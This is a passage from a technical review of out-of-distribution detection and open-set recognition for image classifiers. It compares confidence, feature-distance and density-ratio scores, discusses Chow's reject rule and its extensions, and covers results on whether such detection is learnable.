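AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered copies of each image, raised SHE's figure on the harder test from 61.21% to 69.66%, the best that Zhang and colleagues found. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) helps explain the drop. All the detectors it examined reacted to covariate shift, and corrupted images of known classes tended to score lower than images of new classes. Such a detector would tend to reject a blurred photograph of a known animal before a clear photograph of an unknown one.

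Wang, Vaze and Han count ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R as images to detect, so a detector that flags more of them would score higher on their benchmark and lower on the full-spectrum one. Rejecting some of these images could be justified, because the classifier would mislabel nearly half of the images it is supposed to accept. Its accuracy fell from 76% to 54% when Zhang and colleagues added ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R to that set. Whether a system should reject known inputs that it would misclassify is a separate dispute.

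Zhang and colleagues formally define a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the reference distribution has almost none. Taken literally, with photographs as the reference, this definition makes drawings of dogs OOD, but their test requires accepting them. That requirement comes from an added rule that an image with a known label counts as ID, so the formal definition alone does not justify the test.

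### Uncertainty and distance

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual detectors are unsuited even to detecting new classes. These detectors measure how uncertain a classifier is or how unusual an input's features are, but neither is the probability that the input came from a different distribution. Li and colleagues think that no small change to the detectors can fix this.

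MSP can be low for an ordinary training image. For example, a photograph of a desk with a monitor on it may get 0.5 for "desk" and 0.5 for "monitor". MSP can also be high for an image from an unknown class. A classifier of cars and trucks needs only the features that separate the two, so if a dog resembles a truck in those features, its MSP can be close to 1.

Li and colleagues demonstrated both errors. For the first, they used human annotations that list every correct label for an ImageNet image. Images with several correct labels produced much higher uncertainty than other ID images, and detectors separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. ImageNet-OOD contains classes from a larger version of ImageNet that are not among the usual 1,000. For the second error, they trained a small network on the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10 and tested it on dogs. It labelled many of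 the dogs as trucks, with nearly the same confidence as for real trucks. Large networks made a similar error on pictures of striped textures, where every logit-based score did about as well as chance.

Distance in feature space has different weaknesses. A common choice is the Mahalanobis score,

$$s(x) = -\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

where $e(x)$ is the vector of features, $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$ in the training data, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary. The score is high if the input lies close to the average of some known class, with less weight on directions in which training features vary a lot.

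The first weakness is that the network may not have learned any feature that sets the new class apart. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. The training task had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%.

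The second weakness is that irrelevant features can obscure useful ones. Li and colleagues reduced the features of four ImageNet networks to between 32 and 256 principal components (the directions of greatest variation), choosing the number that gave the best AUROC on the OOD images. This raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one vision transformer, the components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of iNaturalist's plants and animals, so a developer without OOD examples cannot know which components to keep.

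To measure how much error comes from indistinguishable features, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images and tested it on new images from both groups. They call this classifier an oracle, since no real detector has such training data. One minus its AUROC is their estimate of the "irreducible error", the error that no score computed from those features can remove. The same limit applies to scores based on logits, because the logits are computed from the features.

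The word "irreducible" needs two qualifications. A curved boundary might separate features that a linear classifier cannot, so the true minimum could be lower. The limit also applies only to one trained network, not to the detection problem. Cats and dogs are visibly different, so another way of training might give them different features. No choice of features, however, can remove overlap in the input space, where the same input can be either ID or OOD.

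### Larger models, combined scores and other repairs

Larger models reduce these errors slowly. Li and colleagues compared twelve models on ImageNet-OOD. The largest was ViT-G/14, a vision transformer pre-trained with DINOv2 on a vast collection of unlabeled images, and it still had an irreducible error above 5%. The best of six real detectors always did worse than the oracle, but selecting features with the help of OOD data closed much of the gap.

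Adding the normalised Mahalanobis and MSP scores worked better than using either alone for some models on textures, but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist. If an unknown image has the same features as a known one, neither score can separate them, so adding the scores doesn't help.

With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and outliers from 597 ImageNet classes, Outlier Exposure improved detection on most sets of new classes, though not on MNIST digits. Li and colleagues report that it also lowered accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than 10%. They attribute this to training for uncertainty on a wide range of pictures, which makes the classifier less able to generalise. This is the same conflict as in the drawn dog example, but here it is a side effect of training. Li and colleagues also report significant harm to accuracy on ordinary ID images, but this does not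 seem to be general. With the same outliers and type of network, Zhang and colleagues measured 94.63% accuracy with Outlier Exposure and 95.06% without it.

Adding an explicit "unknown" class worked only for unknowns like the ones in training. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. The network then labeled bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice.

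Other methods measure epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about a model's parameters due to limited data. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate, although unknown classes remain just as possible. In their experiment with a Bayesian last layer, detection got worse with more data. The objection is strongest for a simple model like this one, because enough ID data will determine its parameters. A flexible network can fit all the ID data while its outputs on other inputs remain undetermined, so the result may not extend to every Bayesian method.

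Generative models seem closer to the right question, because they estimate $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, the probability density of ID inputs. But the probability that an input is OOD also depends on the density of OOD inputs and on the unknown share:

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\alpha\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{\alpha\, p_{\text{out}}(x) + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

Li and colleagues give an example with one-dimensional inputs. ID inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and OOD inputs with mean 2, both with variance 1. The model is a normal distribution with variance 1 and an adjustable mean $\mu$, and its density is the score. With $\mu = 0$, the model matches the ID distribution exactly, and the AUROC is 85.5%. As $\mu$ goes to minus infinity, the model fits the ID data very badly, but the AUROC rises to 92.1% because the score then ranks smaller numbers as more familiar.

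The example shows that a better density model can be a worse detector, but it does not offer a better method. If the OOD inputs had mean −2 instead, the accurate model would still reach 85.5%, while the distorted one would fall to 7.9%. The accurate model is the safer choice when the location of the OOD inputs is unknown. Li and colleagues propose estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but this has the same difficulty. The formula for that probability contains $p_{\text{out}}$ and $\alpha$, neither of which can be learned from ID training data.

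Their experiments do show that the problem is practical. They fitted one normal distribution per class to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features and gradually replaced the fitted covariance with a trivial one. The fit to ID data got worse while detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. A Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, detected iNaturalist images fairly well but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately despite never having trained on them. The generative model in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* had a mean AUROC of only 25.8% on corrupted ImageNet images when plain log-likelihood was the score, which is far below chance. (The paper also tests other scores.)

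Density also depends on distinctions that may not matter to the user. If half of the training images show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captures these frequencies would make an ordinary dog look much more suspicious than an ordinary cat.

### Whether an imperfect proxy is good enough

A developer could grant that MSP measures the wrong quantity and keep using it because unfamiliar images usually get lower scores. We can test this argument with the results from Li and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of OOD images that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet images. With random scores, 95% would pass.

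| OOD images | Score | ResNet-18 | ViT-G/14 with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | MSP | 83.2 | 56.2 |
| ImageNet-OOD | Maximum logit | 84.6 | 44.8 |
| Textures | MSP | 71.0 | 48.0 |
| Textures | Maximum logit | 57.1 | 34.4 |

The scores clearly help distinguish new classes from known ones. Even ResNet-18 with MSP rejects about 17% of new-class images and only 5% of known ones, and the large model with the maximum logit rejects 55% of new-class images at the same 5%. Suppose 1,000 pictures arrive and 200 show new classes. ResNet-18 with MSP rejects 40 known and about 34 unknown pictures, so the unknown share among accepted pictures falls only from 20% to 18%. The large model rejects 40 known and about 110 unknown pictures, which lowers the share to about 10.5%. That would be useful for deciding which pictures a person should check first, but it is not enough for a system that must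 not label unknown conditions.

Averages also hide the cases where the proxy fails. A detector that does well on average may still be no better than chance on striped textures, and the developer does not know in advance which unknown inputs it will meet. The criticism from Li and colleagues is therefore most convincing as an argument against guarantees of performance on unknown inputs. They also claim that the whole approach is flawed, but their own figures do not fully support this, since they show large gains from better models.

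One of their language experiments also shows why the type of shift matters. They tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a dataset of sentences based on image captions, MSP accepted 95.6% of examples, no better than chance. Li and colleagues count this as failure. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so under open-set recognition the system should accept these sentences, like the drawn dog. QNLI, a question-answering dataset, is a different task and so a fairer test of rejection. There MSP accepted 82.6%. (The text of the paper says more than 92%, but its table gives 82.6% to 88.4% for the four scores.)

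### What "unknown" means after training on web data

The gains from larger models are hard to interpret because a model pre-trained on a huge image collection may already have seen the supposedly unknown classes. Li and colleagues found clear signs of this in a comparison of 54 models. When models were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on the usual 1,000 classes, their AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped, although their accuracy on the known classes hardly changed. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K, so these models had seen its classes in pre-training, even though those classes were not among the final 1,000 labels.

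Vision-language models such as CLIP make the older definition even harder to apply. They learn from images paired with text from the web and have no fixed list of classes. To classify an image, the user writes a list of labels, called the query set. The model turns the image and each label into vectors and picks the label whose vector is most similar to the image's.

*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) defines an unknown class as one absent from the query set, the list of class names the user gives the model. If the user lists only "cat" and "truck", a dog is unknown, even if the model trained on thousands of dogs. Adding "dog" to the list makes it known without further training. A drawing of a dog is not necessarily shifted from the training data either, because these models train on web data, which include drawings as well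 as photographs. To detect the drawing as shifted, the developer has to specify another reference, such as the photographs that a particular application normally receives.

Miller and colleagues tested this kind of open-set recognition by classifying each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images twice. The first query set contained all 1,000 class names. The second left out the image's own class, so every answer was wrong and the model should have rejected the image. They then measured how well various scores separated the first run's correct answers from the second run's errors.

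Six models from 2021 to 2023 all did poorly. The table shows the least accurate, CLIP, and the most accurate, LanguageBind. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct when the threshold keeps 95% of the correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Score | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1% | MSP | 79.7% | 46.2% |
| CLIP | 62.1% | Cosine similarity | 72.2% | 42.5% |
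| LanguageBind | 78.5% | MSP | 83.9% | 54.7% |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% | Entropy of the softmax probabilities | 85.4% | 58.4% |

Accepting every answer would give a precision of 38% for CLIP and 44% for LanguageBind, because the 50,000 forced errors outnumber the correct answers. The thresholds in the table still accept about 69% of the forced errors for CLIP with MSP and about 53% for LanguageBind with entropy. With a threshold strict enough to make 95% of accepted answers correct, even the best combination of model and score rejected almost 89% of the correct answers.

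MSP also did better than the highest cosine similarity in these results, which reverses the usual ranking of scores. CLIP's logits are its cosine similarities multiplied by a constant, so ranking images by the highest similarity is the same as ranking them by the maximum logit. The result suggests that the maximum logit's advantage over MSP with ordinary classifiers need not carry over to vision-language models.

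Miller and colleagues found that adding more and more labels to the query set made both classification and rejection worse, because the model assigned the extra labels to images it had previously classified correctly. This counts against the obvious solution of including every imaginable class so that nothing is unknown.

Pre-training also affects what a benchmark can measure. Zhang and colleagues require that any outlier images used in training come from different classes than the OOD test images, since otherwise the test becomes ordinary supervised classification. CLIP and DINOv2 may not meet this requirement, because their very large training collections may include the test classes. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, CLIP was much better than a conventionally trained classifier on far OOD but not clearly better on near OOD, while a linear classifier on DINOv2's features did better on both.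 These results show that pre-trained features help to exclude classes missing from a chosen list, but measuring how well the models detect a class they have never seen in any form would require test classes known to be absent from the pre-training data.

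## The view that a system should reject whatever it would get wrong

Suppose the skin classifier wrongly labels a picture "eczema". The patient may have another of the 26 known conditions, or a rare condition that isn't on the list. The wrong treatment can do harm in both cases, so some researchers argue that a system should reject any input it would probably get wrong, whatever the reason. In open-set recognition, by contrast, the system should accept every picture of a known condition, including the ones it will mislabel.

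### Chow's rule

The oldest version of this idea leaves out unknown classes. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, credit it to a 1970 paper by Chow. A wrong label costs 1, a right label costs nothing, and rejecting an input costs $c$. Let $r(x)$ be the conditional error, the probability that the best available label for $x$ is wrong:

$$r(x) = 1 - \max_k P(k \mid x)$$

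Labelling an input incurs an average loss of $r(x)$ and rejecting it incurs a loss of $c$, so the system minimizes its expected loss by accepting when $r(x) \le c$. With $c = 0.3$, it accepts an input if the most likely class has a probability of at least 0.7. If a picture has a probability of 0.55 for eczema and 0.45 for another condition, its conditional error is 0.45, which is above 0.3, so the system rejects it.

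MSP estimates the largest class probability, so thresholding it amounts to Chow's rule with an estimate in place of the true value. It measures the right quantity for detecting misclassified known inputs, even if it has faults as a detector of new classes.

The cost $c$ can be hard to set when errors and rejections have different units, such as years of error in an age estimate and minutes of an expert's time. Franc and colleagues consider two alternatives. A user can cap the error rate among accepted inputs and accept as many as possible, or fix the share of inputs to accept and minimise the error rate among them. They prove that the best rule in both cases is still a threshold on $r(x)$, sometimes with a random choice for inputs exactly at the threshold. The threshold can be higher than the cap on the error rate. If half of all inputs have a conditional error of 0 and the other half have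 0.2, a system with a cap of 10% can accept them all, because their average error is 10%.

Chow's rule fails when unknown classes appear, because $r(x)$ compares only the known classes. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) notes that classifiers that reject this way handle ambiguity between known classes, but confidently assign a known class to an unknown input far from the decision boundary.

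### The rule when unknown inputs occur

*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) extends Chow's rule to a test mixture in which a share $\alpha$ of inputs is OOD. Let $d$ be the loss for accepting an OOD input, and let the loss for rejecting one be zero. Let $g(x) = p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density. If $g(x) = 2$, inputs like $x$ are twice as common among OOD inputs as among ID inputs.

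At any point $x$, ID inputs occur with weight $(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and OOD inputs with weight $\alpha\,p_{\text{out}}(x)$. The expected costs of the two options, up to a common factor, are

$$\text{accept: } (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\,r(x) + \alpha\,p_{\text{out}}(x)\,d \qquad\qquad \text{reject: } (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\,c$$

The system should accept when the first cost is no larger than the second. Dividing both by $(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the rule

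$$r(x) + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,d\,g(x) \;\le\; c$$

Take $c = 0.3$ and $d = 1$. When 20% of inputs are unknown, the weight on $g$ is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

| Unknown share | $r$ | $g$ | Left side of the rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.225 | Accept |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | Reject |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.55 | Reject |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.09 | Accept |

The second input certainly comes from a known class, but it is too ambiguous to label. The third would be easy to label if it came from a known class, but there is a one-in-three chance that it doesn't. When only 2% of inputs are unknown, that chance falls to about 4%, so the system should accept it.

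The decision depends on both $r$ and $g$. When 20% of inputs are unknown, an input with $r = 0.05$ is accepted if $g = 0$ but rejected if $g = 2$, so classification confidence alone isn't enough. An input with $g = 0$ is accepted if $r = 0.1$ but rejected if $r = 0.35$, so an OOD score alone isn't enough either. One quantity suffices only in special cases. If no unknowns occur, the rule reduces to Chow's, which depends only on $r$. If all known inputs are equally easy to classify, the decision depends only on $g$.

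The α-risk that assigns a loss of 1 to every mistake is the case $c = d = 1$. Under it, a system never gains by rejecting an input that is certainly ID, since $r(x)$ is always below 1. This view instead makes the loss for a rejection lower than the loss for a wrong label.

The two kinds of error may also differ in how much harm they do. If mislabelling a rare condition does ten times as much harm as confusing two common ones, then $d = 10$. The left side for the input in the last row rises from 0.09 to about 0.46, so the system should reject it even though unknowns are rare. If rejecting an unknown input also incurs a loss, such as a specialist's fee, $d$ is the loss from accepting it minus the loss from rejecting it.

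### Setting limits instead of costs

Franc and colleagues' 2023 paper also gives two models that replace costs with limits. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of ID inputs that the system accepts. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of OOD inputs it accepts, and precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID.

| Model | What the user sets | What the system minimises | When it accepts |
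|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based | $c$, $d$ and the unknown share | Expected cost | $r + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,d\,g \le c$ |
| Bounded TPR-FPR | A minimum TPR and a maximum FPR | Error rate among accepted ID inputs | $r + \mu g \le \lambda$ |
| Bounded precision-recall | A minimum recall, a minimum precision and the unknown share | Error rate among accepted ID inputs | $r + \mu g \le \lambda$ |

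In all three models, the best label for an accepted input is the one an ideal classifier would give if there were no unknowns. The constants $\mu$ and $\lambda$ depend on the limits and on the two distributions, and the system may have to accept or reject inputs exactly at the threshold at random. Unlike the TPR-FPR model, the precision-recall model depends on the share of inputs that are unknown, because the same FPR gives a lower precision when unknowns are more common. If 25% of inputs are unknown and the system accepts 70% of ID inputs, it can accept at most 23% of OOD inputs and still have a precision of 90%.

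Their synthetic example shows how the two quantities trade off. Each input is a single number. Known inputs come from three classes centred at −1, 1 and 3, and the remaining 25% of inputs are unknowns clustered tightly around 3. At that point an ideal classifier gives the third class a probability of about 91%, so it is confident where the unknowns are. The system had to accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of unknown ones. A threshold on $r$ alone could not meet both limits. A threshold on $g$ alone met them with an error rate of 15.7% among accepted known inputs, and the best combination reduced this to 13.3%. Both had an AUROC of 88%, so AUROC didn't reflect the improvement.

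The tests on real images are less convincing. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and 80% of ID images accepted, the error rate among accepted ID images was 0.676% for MSP, 0.665% for a nearest-neighbour score and 0.652% for the two combined. The combination's gain over MSP is about two images on a test set of 10,000. The limit on accepted OOD images was also loose enough for every method to meet it, so this comparison hardly tests the trade-off. The combination did keep the nearest-neighbour score's higher AUROC (89.6% with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, compared with 87.1% for MSP). But with zero weight on the nearest-neighbour score, the combination is the same as MSP, so it cannot do worse than MSP on the data used to choose the weight.

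### High confidence in the wrong kind of probability

In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023), Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues derived the same kind of rule from a limit on the total share of inputs rejected. They also proved that MSP can make arbitrarily bad decisions about unknown classes. A network trained only on known classes estimates how likely each class is if the input is known. Two pictures with invented probabilities show how this differs from how likely each class is overall.

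| | Class A | Class B | Class C | Unknown | Ideal MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First picture | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Second picture | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The MSP for the second picture is 0.09 divided by the total for the known classes, 0.10, which gives 0.9. Any threshold that accepts the first picture also accepts the second, although the second is almost certainly unknown. This would happen even if the network's probabilities were perfect. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that the maximum logit can also fail because it, too, contains no information about the OOD distribution.

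The proof shows that such failures are possible, and recent work suggests that they matter in practice. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) studies unknown inputs so close to a known class that an ordinary classifier accepts them with high confidence. Its method combines evidence about the predicted class with evidence about how well the input fits the known data overall, using known examples to set their relative weight. On bird species, aircraft and hard ImageNet classes, it made substantially fewer of these confident errors than other methods that rejected the same share of known inputs. This supports using more than confidence to decide what to reject, though the work concerns unknown inputs, not misclassified known ones.

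### Estimating the density ratio

To apply the rule, a developer needs estimates of both $r$ and $g$. One minus MSP is a natural estimate of $r$. The ratio $g$ is much harder to estimate because it involves the OOD distribution, which a developer can't learn from ID data alone.

One solution from Narasimhan and colleagues is to use an existing OOD score as a stand-in for the ratio. They tested two such scores, with 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known classes. The residual score measures how much of an image's features lies outside the main directions of the training features, and the norm score measures how large the features are. They compared both with MSP and with SIRC, an earlier heuristic that multiplies a confidence score by a function of an OOD score. The table gives the average weighted error over all rejection rates for some of the OOD datasets, where an accepted unknown counts three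 times as much as a misclassified known image. Lower values are better.

| OOD images | MSP | SIRC with residual | New rule with residual | New rule with norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 | 0.337 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 0.227 | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.261 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 | 0.270 |
| New classes (ImageNet-O) | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 | 0.333 |

The new rule was the best method on five of eight OOD datasets when it used the residual score, but it was worse than plain MSP on all eight when it used the norm score. The right formula can therefore still perform badly if the estimate of $g$ is bad, and a developer without OOD examples can't check the estimate.

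The other solution uses unlabelled inputs collected after deployment, which mix ID and OOD inputs. A second classifier learns to tell these from the training data, and its output gives an estimate of $p_{\text{mix}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, where $p_{\text{mix}}$ is the density of the mixture. If a share $\pi$ of the mixture is ID, then

$$g(x) = \frac{p_{\text{mix}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x) - \pi}{1-\pi}$$

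For example, if 90% of the mixture is ID and an input is 1.1 times as common in the mixture as in the training data, then $g$ is (1.1 − 0.9)/0.1, or 2. Narasimhan and colleagues estimate $\pi$ from inputs that are certainly not OOD. For these inputs $g$ is zero, so the ratio of their frequency in the mixture to their frequency in the training data equals $\pi$.

In one experiment with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the OOD images in the mixture and the test came from the same source, and this method had the lowest cost on five of seven datasets. In another, the mixture contained random images while the OOD test images came from five other datasets, and the method was best on only one. The method works well when future unknowns resemble those already encountered, which can sometimes be assumed for a system in regular use but not for a new one.

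Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, minimised a weighted sum of the error rate on accepted ID inputs and the FPR, subject to a minimum TPR, and again found that the optimal score is $r$ plus a multiple of $g$. SIRC combines its two scores differently, so it isn't optimal in general, even if both scores are perfect. Their method also learns from an unlabelled mixture, and in their experiments it did better than SIRC and existing OOD detectors.

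### How misclassified inputs affect open-set results

In *The Devil Is in the Wrongly-Classified Samples*, Cen, Luan and colleagues (2023) studied unified open-set recognition, in which a system should accept known inputs that it classifies correctly and reject both misclassified known inputs and unknown ones. They trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and used TinyImageNet images as unknowns. The next table gives AUROC in percent for MSP, ODIN and PROSER. ODIN softens the softmax and slightly alters each image before scoring it, and PROSER trains with generated stand-ins for unknown classes.

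| | MSP | ODIN | PROSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct against unknown | 84.7 | 88.4 | 87.0 |
| Correct against misclassified | 85.7 | 80.8 | 77.8 |
| Misclassified against unknown | 50.6 | 64.4 | 62.6 |
| Ordinary open-set recognition | 75.6 | 81.7 | 79.2 |
| Unified open-set recognition | 84.9 | 86.7 | 84.8 |

With MSP, misclassified known images score almost exactly like unknown ones. The AUROC for separating the two is 50.6%, compared with 84.7% for separating correctly classified known images from unknown ones. The network classifies 73.3% of known images correctly, so its AUROC for ordinary open-set recognition is 0.733 × 84.7 + 0.267 × 50.6, or 75.6%. Much of the apparent failure to detect unknowns therefore comes from known images that the network misclassifies. In the unified task these images should be rejected, and the AUROC rises to 84.9% with the same network and scores. The increase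 shows that the scores fit this task better, not that the system is more reliable.

The choice of task also affects which training methods score well. Pre-training on a large image collection raised accuracy on the known classes from 73% to 86%, and made correctly classified images easier to separate from both misclassified and unknown ones. Training on outlier images generally helped only to separate out the unknown ones. In an experiment with video clips, the outlier method EB raised the AUROC for ordinary open-set recognition from 79.7% to 86.5%, but lowered it for the unified task from 88.4% to 85.3%. *OpenMix* (2023) likewise found that Outlier Exposure did not help detect misclassified inputs.

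### Testing for failures instead of outliers

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object that many OOD papers say they aim to prevent classifier errors but then test whether a method detects outliers. Jaeger and colleagues would instead test whether the method detects the classifier's errors.

This view removes the dispute over whether a drawing of a known class is ID or OOD. If the classifier labels a drawing of a dog "dog", the system should accept it, and if it labels the drawing "truck", the system should reject it. Because the correct decision depends on the classifier, a training method that makes a network worse can raise the AUROC for error detection by adding errors that are easy to detect. To avoid rewarding this, Jaeger and colleagues use the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all thresholds.

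One study compared methods from four research fields on six datasets, including wildlife photographs and microscope images of tissue. The tests covered ordinary images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. No method beat the softmax baseline, maximum softmax probability (MSP), across the whole range. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, the average error rate on ordinary images was 7.0% with MSP and 8.8% with the maximum logit. On corrupted images, the rates were 28.9% and 31.2%. The maximum logit did better with TinyImageNet images as unknowns (27.0% against 32.1%), but slightly worse with SVHN's house numbers (54.4% against 53.3%).

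Overall, OOD methods did best on new classes that look very different from the known ones. But in the tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues removed the misclassified known images to focus on the unknowns, so these results measure how well a method separates unknowns from correctly classified images, which is easier than the full task.

Rounding can also make MSP look worse than it is. Computers often store a probability very close to 1 as exactly 1, which makes it impossible to rank the most confident predictions against one another. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers raised MSP's AUROC for detecting errors from 85.9% to 94.9%. Some published comparisons may have underrated MSP for this reason.

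### Whether merging the errors hides which one occurred

A developer may object that the two errors need different remedies. An ambiguous picture of a common condition may only need a second photograph, while a rare condition needs a specialist and perhaps a new class in the next version of the classifier. If the system only outputs "rejected", nobody knows which remedy to use.

The optimal rule doesn't have to lose this information, because it computes the two terms separately before adding them, so the system can report the reason along with its decision. In the earlier example, the input with $r = 0.35$ and $g = 0$ fails entirely because of ambiguity. The input with $r = 0.05$ and $g = 2$ gets 0.50 of its total of 0.55 from the chance that it is unknown.

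Another option is to treat "unknown" as one of the possible answers. *Holistic Uncertainty Estimation For Open-Set Recognition* (2024) does this for tasks such as face recognition by adding a class for people outside the gallery of known faces. It measures uncertainty over all the answers, so a clear stranger can be labelled "unknown" with low uncertainty, while an ambiguous face gets high uncertainty. Two faces at the same distance from the nearest known person can also get different uncertainties. In one illustration they get 0.91 and 0.64, because the first face is also close to a second known person.

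The objection is stronger against results reported as a single number. In the table from Cen and colleagues, MSP and PROSER have nearly the same AUROC on the unified task, 84.9% and 84.8%. But PROSER is better at separating correct images from unknown ones by more than 2 percentage points, and worse at separating them from misclassified ones by almost 8. A developer who expects many rare conditions would want to know this. Reporting the separate comparisons next to the combined figure solves the problem and takes little extra work.

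A system's scores determine whether it can identify why it rejected a particular input. MSP scores don't allow this, since their AUROC for telling misclassified images from unknown ones is close to 50%, which is chance level. Jaeger and colleagues tested one measure meant to capture uncertainty about the model, which should be high for new classes, and another meant to capture ambiguity in the data. The measure of model uncertainty showed no general advantage on shifted data, so the two measures did not separate the causes in practice.

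The network's features contain more of this information than MSP does. Cen and colleagues found that the features of misclassified images resemble those of correctly classified images more than those of unknown ones. They also tested a score that compares an image's features with those of the training images and of five examples from each unknown class. Their results for the pre-trained network imply an AUROC of about 88% for telling misclassified images from unknown ones, compared with 56% for MSP. This score was worse than MSP at separating correctly classified images from misclassified ones (79.6% against 89.6%), so the system would need both scores. It would also need examples of the unknown classes, which developers of open-set systems usually don't have.

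## Why the usual risk cannot be learned from known classes alone

The best rule for rejecting inputs depends on the unknown share and on where the OOD inputs lie, and neither can be determined from ID training data. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that, if the α-risk is the criterion, in general no algorithm can do without this information, however many examples of the known classes it has. They note that OOD detection with several known classes is also called open-set recognition, so the result covers both tasks. Fang and colleagues' longer 2024 version adds parallel results for AUROC, and the theorem numbers below follow that version.

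These results concern the information in the training data, not computing time. Factoring a large number is computationally hard because nobody knows a fast way to find the factors, even though the number determines them. Here, the data don't contain the answer. Fang and colleagues count any mapping from training samples to rules as an algorithm, however long it would take to run, and the theorems apply to all such mappings. If open-set learning is "intractable" in this sense, no sample size is large enough, and faster computers don't help.

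### Two overlapping intervals

The following example, calculated from the definitions and not taken from either paper, shows the difficulty. Suppose there is one known class, each input is a single number, and every mistake has a loss of 1. ID inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and OOD inputs are uniform on [0.5, 1.5]. A good rule accepts everything below 0.5 and rejects everything above 1. The overlap, from 0.5 to 1, contains half of the ID inputs and half of the OOD inputs.

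Accepting the whole overlap gives an ID risk of 0 and an OOD risk of 0.5. Rejecting it gives an ID risk of 0.5 and an OOD risk of 0. The table shows the resulting α-risk for three values of the unknown share.

| Treatment of the overlap | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all of it | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Accept half of it | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reject all of it | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
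| Best possible | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The best rule accepts inputs in the overlap when α is 0.2 and rejects them when α is 0.8. The training data are the same in both cases because they contain only ID inputs, which here are numbers between 0 and 1. Collecting more of these inputs therefore gives no more information about α.

Suppose an algorithm accepts a fraction $t$ of the overlap, on average over training samples. Its α-risk exceeds the best possible by $0.3(1-t)$ when α is 0.2 and by $0.3t$ when α is 0.8. These amounts add up to 0.3, so at least one is 0.15 or more. The definition of learnability covers every α from 0 to 1. The excess is $0.5(1-t)$ when α is 0 and $0.5t$ when α is 1, so the worst case is at least 0.25. Neither bound depends on the sample size, so letting the required sample size vary with the distribution, as the 2021 definition of open-set learning does, doesn't help.

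The algorithm would fail here even if a programmer wrote the intervals for both known and OOD inputs into its code, because the right treatment of the overlap depends on α. It can still learn to accept numbers below 0.5 and reject numbers above 1. "Not learnable" means that a gap to the best α-risk remains, and here the gap comes entirely from the overlap.

### The linear condition

Fang and colleagues turn this observation into a general test. For a fixed algorithm and sample size, the average α-risk is $(1-\alpha)$ times the average ID risk plus $\alpha$ times the average OOD risk. The training sample doesn't depend on α, so neither average changes with α, and the average α-risk is linear in α.

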